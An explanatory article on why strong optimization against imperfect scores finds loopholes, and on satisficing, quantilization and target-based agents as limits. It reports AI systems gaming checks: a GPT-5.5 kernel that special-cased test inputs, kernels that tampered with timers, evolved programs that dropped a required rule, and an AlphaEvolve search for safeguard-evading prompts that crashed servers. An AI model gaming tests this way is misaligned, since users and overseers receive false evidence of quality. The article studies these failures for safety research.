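# Limiting optimization strength in design search

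## Why the highest-scoring design is often a loophole

Design search uses an automatic procedure to find a design that does well on a written specification. The procedure generates candidate designs, scores them and returns one. The designs may be mechanical parts, drug molecules or computer programs. The procedure may be a classical optimizer or an AI agent that writes and runs its own optimization code. The search optimizes the score, which comes from the specification, a physics simulator, a test suite or a learned predictor (a model trained on past designs to estimate the result of a slower test).

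Users usually need more from a design than its score covers. A design's true quality is how well it meets all of those needs, including any that the specification omits. For example, a metal bracket that holds a pump to a wall might be scored by the static load it carries in simulation, with its weight fixed, while the specification omits the pump's vibration. A bracket with all its metal in a few slender arms, lined up with the load, might score very well and crack within a week. A design like this is a loophole, which means it scores well because the score misses or misjudges a requirement that the design violates. Here the score misses vibration, but it could also misjudge strength if a bug in the simulator made thin arms seem stronger than they are. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which discusses recorded cases, draws a similar line between flawed scoring rules and flaws in the environment where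 the search runs.

The unspecified failure region is the set of designs that fail in ways the specification does not mention. Nobody can draw its boundary in advance, because anyone who knew where it was would have included it in the specification.

A reference distribution is a probability distribution over conventional designs, such as the brackets that competent human engineers would produce. A limited search starts by drawing at random from this distribution. Most of these brackets survive vibration even though the specification doesn't require it, because engineers have habits, such as using thick arms and rounded corners, that guard against more than the specification lists. Optimization strength is how far selection by score moves the output away from the reference distribution. It is zero when the search takes one bracket at random, small when it keeps the best of ten, and greatest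 under full maximization, which returns the highest-scoring design available.

Optimization strength matters because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens with language models. At first, high scores go along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the outputs into regions that were rare in the scoring model's training data, where its scores become unreliable.

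### Selection favors designs whose scores are too high

A score is an estimate, so it equals a design's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero for a design picked at random, the highest score among a thousand designs will be too high on average. This is because a design can rank first by being good, by having a score that is too high, or both, while a design whose score is too low is less likely to rank first.

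Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of what was being sold. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids on the same land totaled $370 million.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one. In its worked example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options move apart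 in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the separation is one unit and 0.07 when it is three. The finalists of a long search are often nearly equal in true value, so they are especially prone to this effect.

More candidates make it worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula which, leaving aside any error common to all the candidates, puts the average overstatement of the best-scoring one at

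(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 candidates κ is 1.54, and for 10,000 it is 3.85. If σ is 1 and half the variance is real, the winner's score is too high by about 0.77 in a field of 10 and by about 1.93 in a field of 10,000.

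On these assumptions, the other half of the winner's lead is real, so searching harder still finds better designs. The chosen design performs worse than its score suggested, but it was still the best choice on the evidence. The case for stopping a search early depends instead on errors that are much larger for some designs than for others.

Learned predictors have errors of that kind. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings using a predictor that takes about a second per wing and a fluid-dynamics simulation that averages about 30 processor-core hours. A search may make 4,096 predictions but only 32 simulations. The predictor's errors vary most on wings unlike those in its training data, and optimization pushes designs toward such wings. Yang and colleagues add that a wing gains an advantage from a failure the predictor cannot detect,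 because its predicted score includes no deduction for it.

A model that is accurate on ordinary cases can still give its highest score to a loophole. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities and built the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat random placement. The common way of evaluating such rules, which relies on a predictive model, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. This can happen because, as their theoretical examples show, a model's errors can be small across the historical data but large on the choices that an optimized rule favors. Training a second model on separate data for the evaluation does not reliably help, since both models can err in the same direction. Repeating an evaluation also does not reveal a missing requirement. The static-load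 simulation would give the slender bracket the same excellent score on every run.

### The bracket example in numbers

Suppose the bracket's score is again the static load it carries in simulation, and the specification omits resistance to vibration. Under the reference distribution, the scores of sound designs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One design in 10,000 is a loophole that scores 6 but breaks under vibration. The simulator is accurate for sound designs, so their scores contain no random error.

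A catalogue of one million brackets from this distribution would contain about 100 loopholes. The table counts the brackets above various scores.

| Score above | Sound brackets | Loopholes | Share that are loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 500,000 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 2 | about 22,700 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 3 | about 1,350 | 100 | 7% |
| 4 | about 32 | 100 | 76% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 100 | over 99% |

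A bracket that scores above 2 is very probably sound and well above average, but three in four brackets that score above 4 will break. The definition of the score doesn't change, but as scores rise, sound brackets run out and the brackets that remain are increasingly ones that exploit loopholes.

A full maximizer picks the highest-scoring bracket. The best sound bracket in a million typically scores a little under 5. Any given sound bracket has about one chance in a billion of scoring above 6, so the chance that at least one of the million does is about 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time, the maximizer returns a loophole. (In a catalogue of several billion, at least one sound bracket probably would score above 6.) An engineer who picked a bracket at random would get a broken one once in 10,000 tries, so maximizing multiplies the risk by nearly 10,000.

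### Why forbidding the loophole is not enough

If the engineers know that vibration is the problem and can simulate it, they should add it to the specification. Often, though, they know only that a particular design failed. Suppose the slender bracket cracks in a field test and they forbid arms thinner than 3 millimeters. Slender arms scored well because they put the metal where the static load runs, and designs that do this still score well. The new winner may have arms of exactly 3 millimeters, or wide arms with slots cut through them, and it will probably crack too.

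The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a search that settles on some option X, after which the designers add a penalty that they think excludes everything wrong with X. The search then settles on the most similar option that avoids the penalty, because that option scores highly for the same reasons X did. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI's goal is human happiness. When its programmers penalize giving people heroin, it plans to give them cocaine, and when they have penalized every known drug, it turns to inventing a new one.

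The argument applies only when the options are too many and too varied for anyone to check them all, and the designers lack an exact test for what they value. Tic-tac-toe is too small for the problem to arise, because a ban on the center square leaves no near-copy of it among the other eight. The problem does arise with molecules, because the set of poisonous ones is so complicated that a short list of banned structures will not cover it.

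Chemical regulation provides an example with human designers. Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient in plastics, disrupts hormones. As restrictions and public concern grew, manufacturers turned to alternatives. The most widely used are two close chemical relatives, bisphenol S and bisphenol F, according to *Beyond Estrogenicity*. European regulation now also classes bisphenol S as toxic to reproduction. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* calls the "BPA-free" label deceptive because buyers cannot tell from it that a newer relative has replaced BPA.

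Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, tested how well patching works with language models. A model wrote scoring rubrics for medical questions, and an adversary then wrote answers meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. A repair step revised each rubric that the adversary had beaten. After the first patch in training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The repairs still helped. In one setting, they cut the average amount by which a new exploit outscored an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. The adversary was also instructed to look for exploits, so an ordinary search might find them less often. In a larger set of 12,147 exploits that turned up while models trained on these rubrics, a third contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. Liu, Mou and colleagues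 (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, repeatedly patched simulated regulations and found that later strategies often kept the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patch.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when an incomplete specification is still safe to optimize. It calls a score unhackable if raising the score's expected value can never lower expected true quality. In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

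Their main theorem covers all the ways a system might act, including at random. Over that whole set, a score that is not constant is unhackable only if it ranks everything exactly as true quality does, or if true quality is itself constant. Randomness makes the condition strict because the score must then also rank gambles as true quality does, such as a middling bracket against a coin flip between an excellent one and a useless one. If the system can choose only from a finite list of options, without mixing them freely, incomplete but unhackable scores always exist, though finding one requires knowing a good deal about true quality.

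Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked in practice. If the score ranks two designs in the wrong order, the error does no harm if the search never reaches them. Whether the search reaches them depends on how hard it optimizes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimization itself.

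Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work within categories that people have actively approved, instead of among all conceivable options minus a blacklist. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the same page that maximizing a goal with ad hoc penalties attached looks doomed. He thought reasonable people would mostly not try to build such a system, and that if a goal can't be defined explicitly, the system should not maximize an explicit definition of it.

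A reference distribution is a softer version of an approved list. It gives most of the probability to designs like those that have worked before and very little to unusual ones, so a search that stays near it avoids most rare failures, including ones nobody has listed. In the bracket example, a search that could multiply the probability of any design by at most 100 would return a loophole at most 1% of the time, even if its designer had never thought of vibration. Staying near the distribution would not help much if failures were common among conventional designs, for example if a tenth of conventional brackets cracked.

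The general aim is called mild optimization. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that paints one car pink when asked and then stops, instead of working on the twentieth decimal place of its score. Three methods apply this aim to design search. Satisficing accepts a design whose score passes a threshold instead of seeking the highest score. Quantilization ranks the designs in the reference distribution by score and returns one at random from the top fraction, say the best 1%. A KL penalty lets the search seek a high expected score but subtracts an amount proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the search's output has moved from the reference distribution.

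## Loopholes that real design searches have found

Many well-documented loopholes are in computer programs, because a computer can run and score thousands of programs without anyone building anything. A common task is writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics processors. A faster kernel makes the model cheaper to run, and both speed and correct output seem easy to test.

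*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined KernelBench, a popular benchmark for writing fast kernels. KernelBench has 250 problems, made up of 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete models. Each problem supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for AI work, and the task is to write a faster kernel that gives the same output. The original evaluation compares the two outputs on random test inputs. If they match, the score is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, so a score of 2 means the kernel ran twice as fast. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the problems to seven leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made five attempts at every problem, and its fastest correct attempt counted.

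### A kernel that returned its input

One problem is to implement ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the dimensions used in the test. Its measured speedup was 374-fold, the largest in the benchmark. For inputs with any other dimensions, the program ran a real ReLU kernel, so a test that varied only the dimensions would not have exposed the shortcut.

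Zhang and colleagues tested each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and required it to be right on all four sets. They kept the dimensions fixed because good kernels are often written for one size, and a program written for a loop of exactly 64 steps can be much faster than one that has to handle any number. The negated inputs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU kernel's.

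Other failures look more like ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance with a shortcut formula that needs fewer passes over the data. Its error was below 0.0001 on inputs between 0 and 1, but reached 0.236 when the inputs were tripled. Zhang and colleagues consider the ReLU kernel deliberate and the variance formula a well-known numerical pitfall. Both kernels score better because they save time by skipping work, and the original test could not detect that the work was missing.

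### How much of the fall came from loopholes

GPT-5.5 had the best average speedup, but it dropped from 1.43 to 0.88 under the revised evaluation, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Besides adding the hidden inputs, Zhang and colleagues had turned on a PyTorch setting called TF32, which sends matrix multiplications to faster circuits at slightly lower precision. Turning it on takes one line of code, and they argue that practitioners routinely do so. With the setting off, a kernel could look fast just by using those circuits itself. Such a kernel works correctly, and its score is too high only because it is compared with an unusually slow version of PyTorch.

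Hidden inputs contributed more to the fall on single operations than on chains of operations. On single operations, the hidden inputs cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then cut it to 0.90. On chains, the faster baseline cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then cut it only to 0.85. On a logarithmic scale, which suits averages of ratios, failures on hidden inputs account for a little under two-fifths of the fall on single operations and about a twentieth on chains.

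The number of problems affected follows the same pattern. In the table, a problem counts as affected by the baseline if the baseline cuts any model's speedup by at least half, and as affected by the hidden inputs if any model's kernel passed the original test but fails on those inputs.

| Type of problem | Baseline only | Hidden inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
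| Chains of operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Complete models (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

So the slow baseline explains most of the headline fall. The models are also skilled at this work. With the hidden inputs still in place, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations in a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default.

Averages understate how much a loophole affects a search for the single best design, though. The benchmark uses a geometric mean, so the ReLU kernel with a 374-fold speedup raises the average over 100 problems by only about 6% compared with a kernel that matched PyTorch. But anyone who picked the kernel with the highest speedup in the whole benchmark would have picked that one.

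Testing on hidden inputs does not catch every loophole. Zhang and colleagues dropped three problems because their reference programs always output zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by writing kernels that returned zeros, for speedups of 34 to 235 times. Because zero was the correct output, no test input could have revealed that the kernels skipped the work the benchmark was meant to measure. The original score also leaves out memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

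After both changes, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the code of each one. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed four of those as real loopholes. One of the four matched numbers in a large table with the wrong target values, but its output was an average over about a billion random entries, so the result was nearly the same. Another replaced a normalization step with a constant and ran only 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch, a speedup that would not have looked suspicious. Four is probably an undercount, because one of the models flagged another eight kernels that contained incorrect algebra but stayed within the permitted error.

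When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models try again, none of the four loopholes remained exploitable. However, kernels written without the dimensions can't run fast.

Other papers have moved the test closer to actual use. *KernelAudit* (2026) argues that checking only a kernel's output leaves violations in its implementation unresolved. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the software that serves AI models to users and measures the whole system's response time and accuracy. Its timing code runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot reach, because some generated kernels had raised their scores by interfering with the timer.

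### Protein sequences that suited the predictor

Unlike a kernel's speed, the fold of a new protein takes laboratory work to measure, so searches usually rely on a learned predictor. In *RosettaSearch*, Kshirsagar, Nie and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise protein sequences so that they would fold into a given shape. A predictor called RosettaFold3 estimated each sequence's structure, and the score included the predictor's confidence in that estimate.

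The confidence score doesn't measure whether a sequence is repetitive, the right length or new. The search returned sequences that repeated short motifs with high confidence scores, sequences that were far too short or too long, and sequences padded with long runs of structurally harmless amino acids. When the prompt included the natural protein's sequence, the language model sometimes returned it. Kshirsagar and colleagues noticed these patterns and added written warnings to the model's feedback, but didn't change the score. For instance, if repeats made up more than 5% of a sequence's six-letter segments, the feedback described the sequence as too repetitive.

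Even with the warnings, only part of the improvement showed up on a second predictor. Kshirsagar and colleagues started from about 400 poor designs from an established tool, and counted a design as successful if its predicted structure had high confidence and closely resembled the target. The search raised the estimated success rate from 7.9% to 20.5% according to RosettaFold3, but only from 3.1% to 5.3% according to Chai-1, an independent predictor that the search never used. Chai-1 generally gives lower scores, so it is fairer to compare the relative increases, which were by a factor of 2.6 for RosettaFold3 and 1.7 for Chai-1.

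A version of the search that left one measure of structural error out of its score did worse on RosettaFold3 (17.1%) and better on Chai-1 (6.7%). That could be chance, because the gap on Chai-1 is five or six proteins. Agreement between two predictors also doesn't show that a protein will fold as intended in the laboratory.

### Programs that broke an unchecked rule

A language model keeps a record, called the KV cache, of every token (a word or piece of a word) that it has read. For long texts the cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers write programs that choose which tokens to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for such programs. A language model repeatedly edited candidate programs, and the search kept the ones that gave high accuracy on tests of finding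 information in long texts. The programs were supposed to discard a fixed share of the cache, but the evaluator did not check that they did.

In two of four runs, the winning program scored 95.6 in a test that required discarding 88% of the cache, nearly matching the 95.7 scored with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which tokens the programs had kept, and discovered that they had kept all of them. An edit had removed the step that cut the ranked list of tokens down to the permitted length. With the step restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, against 84.6 for the best program from the team's other work.

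Such an edit can arise without anyone intending it. If a language model makes enough changes to a program, one may happen to break an unchecked rule, and selection will keep that change if the resulting program scores highest. This happened again in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073 the search had found a valid program that scored 90.7, close to the team's best at that level of compression. By round 1,264 a program with the same missing step had replaced it, scoring 95.6. Comments in the code marked that step as off limits, but the search software did not enforce them. As a remedy, Poudel and colleagues describe having the evaluator reject any output of the wrong length, however accurate the resulting answers are.

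An impossible score can also reveal a loophole. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps and with the largest possible sum of radii. The best valid sum was about 2.636, and the square's area makes any sum above 2.88 impossible. When the programs were not screened for cheating, the stronger of two models produced some that scored above 10 billion by exploiting flaws in the evaluation.

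With screening on, a separate agent flagged 7.8% to 16.6% of the stronger model's programs as exploits, depending on the setup, and none of the weaker model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more screening, although they tested only two models on one problem, with two runs per setup. Screening did not improve the best valid result, which was 2.636 with and without it.

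Google DeepMind researchers had a similar experience with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, scoring each by its errors on validation data.

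Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement was noise. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and the search tended to select designs that had been lucky, another case of the winner's curse. Training each design several times reduced the problem. The final probe did improve on the kind the search began with, with a weighted error of 2.53% on separate test data compared with 3.53%. The researchers' best hand-designed probe did about as well, at 2.50%.

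Kramár and colleagues found a true loophole in a separate search, which used AlphaEvolve to look for prompts that would get past the safeguards. The score counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found prompts that crashed the server, so no response came back. Counting a missing response as a failure mitigated the problem. The researchers write that surprises like this were common. They recommend starting with small runs, tracking measures that the search does not optimize, and investigating when those measures diverge from the score.

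### Whether patching ends the problem

Some of these repairs worked because a program could check the missing requirement exactly, for example by counting how many tokens another program kept. Often, though, designers can describe what they want only in words. Liu and colleagues, whose work on patched regulations came up earlier, tested repeated patching in such cases using SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems.

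Of the 72 systems, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before anyone closed certain known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 place the same loopholes in invented worlds. A language model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan for scoring well. Its instructions do not mention loopholes. A second model simulates the plan by translating it into actions from a fixed list, working out their consequences and assigning a score. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of plan more likely. After each round, a written patch forbids every exploit that succeeded, and any later plan that violates a patch scores zero.

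In the 32 reconstructed regulations, the trained model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that real amendments later closed. The model could have read about some of these cases before the experiment, but it also found about half of the planted loopholes.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the reconstructed systems. The search found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each system, 219 in all, and was still finding new ones at the end. Patching the loopholes reduced the benefit of exploiting them. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five systems, and in four of the five no plan passed in the final round. The later, low-scoring plans often still used old mechanisms because the patches had forbidden only one visible form of an exploit, which is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy.

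The simulated drug-patent rules, like the real American ones, needed several rounds of patches, and these roughly followed the order of the real reforms. The earliest resembled a change that Congress made in 2003, and the next ones resembled a restriction that the Supreme Court imposed in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

Harsher penalties made little difference either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring schemes by up to 20, the first loophole took longer to appear, but the model still found most of the known ones.

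### Limits on training in the same experiment

Liu and colleagues also tried to limit the training itself in three of the reconstructed systems, which cover insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. They measured recall, the share of known loopholes that the model found at some point in the run. Lower recall means the limit worked better.

| Limit | Settings | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
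| None | | 0.70 |
| Lower sampling temperature | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 (normally 1.0) | 0.70, 0.67, 0.57 |
| KL anchoring | five strengths, 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Entropy regularization | three strengths, 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Resetting the trained weights | every three steps | 0.67 |

Sampling temperature controls how often a language model departs from its most probable words. Lowering it to 0.3 gave the best result, and raising it to 1.5 increased recall to 0.80. Liu and colleagues explain that a low temperature reduces the variety of plans, which is the training's only source of exploration, useful or not. KL anchoring penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Making this penalty 500 times stronger produced no consistent trend.

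Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Each system's recall changes in steps of 0.1, so a change from 0.70 to 0.67 could be a single loophole out of about 30. Even the drop to 0.57 would be only four loopholes.

The failure of KL anchoring shows how much the method depends on its reference distribution, which here was the original language model. That model already produced many of the exploits. Across all 32 reconstructed regulations, Liu and colleagues drew as many plans from it as the training run had used, without training it or showing it any patches. Those plans exploited 54% of the known loopholes, compared with 61% after training. A penalty that keeps a model close to this starting point cannot be expected to remove exploits that are already common there. The ReLU kernel raises the same concern, because GPT-5.5 needed at most five attempts to produce it.

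Recall is also a harsh measure of a limited search, because it counts a loophole in full even if only one plan in hundreds contains it. A limit could make loopholes much rarer in the plans a search returns while barely changing recall. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect KL anchoring to stop a model from ever finding loopholes, but it doesn't show how often an anchored search would return one.

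The simulation adds uncertainty because language models played the institutions and judged which loopholes matched. Human reviewers found that the judge was right on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, and they accepted about 90% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. Liu and colleagues did not test human review or formal verification of the rules, and they say their negative results on defenses apply only to standard limits on a model in this setup.

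## Satisficing: accepting a design that is good enough

The simplest way to limit a design search is to stop at the first design that is good enough. An engineer sets a threshold score beforehand, and a program generates and scores candidates one at a time until one reaches it. The economist Herbert Simon named this strategy satisficing. His *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978) describes people who cannot list all their options or work out every consequence. They form an idea of how good an option they should find, then choose the first one that meets it.

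A threshold makes the computation easier. Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that a minimum payoff adds just one more inequality to a planning problem. Once a plan satisfies it, nobody has to check whether a better plan exists. Thresholds can also handle several requirements at once. A bracket can have separate thresholds for load, weight and cost, so the engineer never has to decide how much extra weight a higher load capacity is worth.

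Simon's concern was limited computing power, though, not faulty scores. A threshold by itself gives no protection against loopholes, because loopholes pass it too.

### Safety depends on the order of the search

When several options pass the threshold, the order in which the search examines them determines which one it returns. Simon's example is a chess player who finds a forced checkmate and plays it without looking for another. If there are several checkmates, it is hard to predict which one the player will choose, because we have no theory of the order in which players examine moves. In design search the programmer chooses the order, and it can matter more than the threshold.

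In the bracket example, 1% of the reference distribution passes a threshold of 2.33. In the catalogue of one million brackets, about 9,900 sound brackets and all 100 loopholes pass.

If the search draws brackets at random until one passes, it needs about 100 draws on average. It is equally likely to return any of the 10,000 or so that pass, so the chance of returning a loophole is about 1%. Because one bracket in 100 passes, discarding the rest multiplies the probability of any design by at most 100, and this limit also applies to failures that nobody has thought of. A quantilizer with q set to 1% has the same bound, since drawing until a bracket passes amounts to sampling from the top 1%.

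Now suppose the program sorts the catalogue and examines the highest-scoring bracket first. That bracket passes, so the program stops. It has satisficed, but it returns the same bracket a maximizer would, and that bracket is nearly always a loophole.

Gradient ascent is harder to judge. It starts from one bracket and repeatedly changes the shape in whatever direction raises the score fastest, stopping when the score passes 2.33. With small steps, it would stop well short of the loopholes that score 6. But it may pass through half-slender brackets that engineers almost never draw, and the reference distribution gives no information about how many of those crack. Neither the threshold nor the failure rate of conventional brackets therefore limits the risk. Most runs could end in a bracket that fails if thinning the arms is the quickest way to raise the simulated load, but perhaps none would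 if thickening them is quicker.

### When a satisficer builds a maximizer

An AI agent that writes its own search code can choose the search order itself. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself may turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level, while a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Putting a maximizer in charge therefore yields at least as much expected utility as leaving the satisficer in charge, unless others punish maximizers specifically. If reaching the level takes a complicated plan, the satisficer may find it easier to become a maximizer than to work out the plan itself.

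Commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that it has no reason to avoid becoming one either, since doing so also meets the threshold. In most cases, then, it is too strong to say that a satisficer "wants" to become a maximizer, because it can meet its threshold without doing so.

One commenter, BruceyB, constructed a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its threshold. A game show contestant has a threshold of 9 paperclips and faces a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it is offered 9, which it can refuse in order to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5 on average, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and so expects 9, which means the contestant has to become a maximizer before the toss. Others noted that an agent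 that commits to a whole strategy in advance would refuse the 9 without rewriting itself, but in this case that means behaving like a maximizer.

In an ordinary design search, an agent asked for a bracket that scores above 2.33 could run a standard optimizer to the end and return the highest-scoring design. That might take one line of code, and the result would meet the threshold. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* makes a similar point about the many intermediate steps in an agent's reasoning, where taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

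Capping the score at the threshold doesn't limit how hard an AI optimizes. In an example from LessWrong, an AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so painting more cars adds nothing. But the AI still maximizes expected utility, so it prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance and can keep using resources to raise the probability.

A rule about how the search draws its design does help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, says that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. Maximizing need not be an effective way to quantilize, because a quantilizer samples actions in proportion to how common they are in its reference distribution. If handing the task to a maximizer is rare in that distribution, it stays rare in the output.

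That reply depends on the reference distribution. Many engineers already use optimization software, so a distribution over everything engineers do would include running an optimizer. It is safer to sample finished designs with a program that the agent cannot change. Armstrong's argument does not apply to a program that can only sample a bracket design, score it and compare the score with a threshold.

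### Thresholds that are too high

Even with random draws, a high enough threshold turns satisficing into maximizing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studied this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options that pay off with unknown probabilities. If the threshold lies between the expected payoffs of the best and second-best options, only the best one is acceptable, so satisficing becomes equivalent to optimization.

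If no option can reach the threshold, the search never settles on one. The agent values each option by how far its average result is above or below the threshold, multiplied by the option's share of past trials. When every option falls short, the ones it has tried least score highest, so it keeps switching. In simulations, adjusting the threshold based on the evidence reduced the agent's losses compared with always choosing the best option.

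When a design search has loopholes, setting the threshold too high may lead to a worse outcome, because exploits can pass a threshold that no sound design can reach. In the circle-packing task that Ishibashi and colleagues used, no valid arrangement can score above 2.88, so a threshold of 3 would have admitted only exploits. In the bracket example, a random draw from the designs that pass a threshold of 5 almost always returns a loophole. The bound still holds, but only about one bracket in 10,000 passes, so the bound allows a 10,000-fold increase in risk and no longer rules anything out. When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, so that a few designs are enormously overrated, raising the threshold far enough can erase the entire gain in true quality.

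Thresholds also tend to rise over time. In Simon's account, people's aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He expected this adjustment to leave people with nearly unique solutions, which is convenient for a theory of choice but undesirable when the score has loopholes. An engineer who raises the threshold after every successful search is maximizing the score step by step.

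### Aiming for a target

A satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, however extreme. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents that must instead meet a target without exceeding it. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) describes their project, SatisfIA, which sets goals as constraints and avoids maximizing any function of the state of the world.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) covers the simplest case, in which the expected total of one quantity must equal a given number. The agent has a model of its possible actions and the probabilities of their results. It first works backward from the end to find the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still achieve after each action. At each step it then does the following:

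1. It gives every action its own target, which is the current target moved, if necessary, to the nearest total achievable after that action.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. When it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now achievable.

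In one example, an agent must bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transportation, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two. If it considers staying home (0 apples) and walking (3 to 6 apples), it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, and otherwise stays home. If it takes public transportation instead, it can achieve an average of 2 to 4 apples, and 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up that range. If it reaches the market, its new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The average, including failed trips, is again 2.5.

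The same post proves that the algorithm achieves the target on average whenever the model is correct and the target was achievable at the start. The random choice in step 3 preserves the average, and so does the rescaling in step 4 because it is linear. Individual outcomes can still vary widely. For example, the agent that takes public transportation comes home with zero, three or six apples.

Extreme actions can also meet a target for an average. The post notes that an agent could achieve any feasible target by randomizing between the policy that maximizes the total and the one that minimizes it. If told to restore the average global temperature of pre-industrial times, it might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Likewise, a bracket search could average a score of 2.5 by returning a loophole that scores 6 half the time and a poor bracket that scores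 −1 the other half. The algorithm allows less extreme actions, but the two actions in step 2 can still be chosen freely, so the target leaves the same gap as a threshold.

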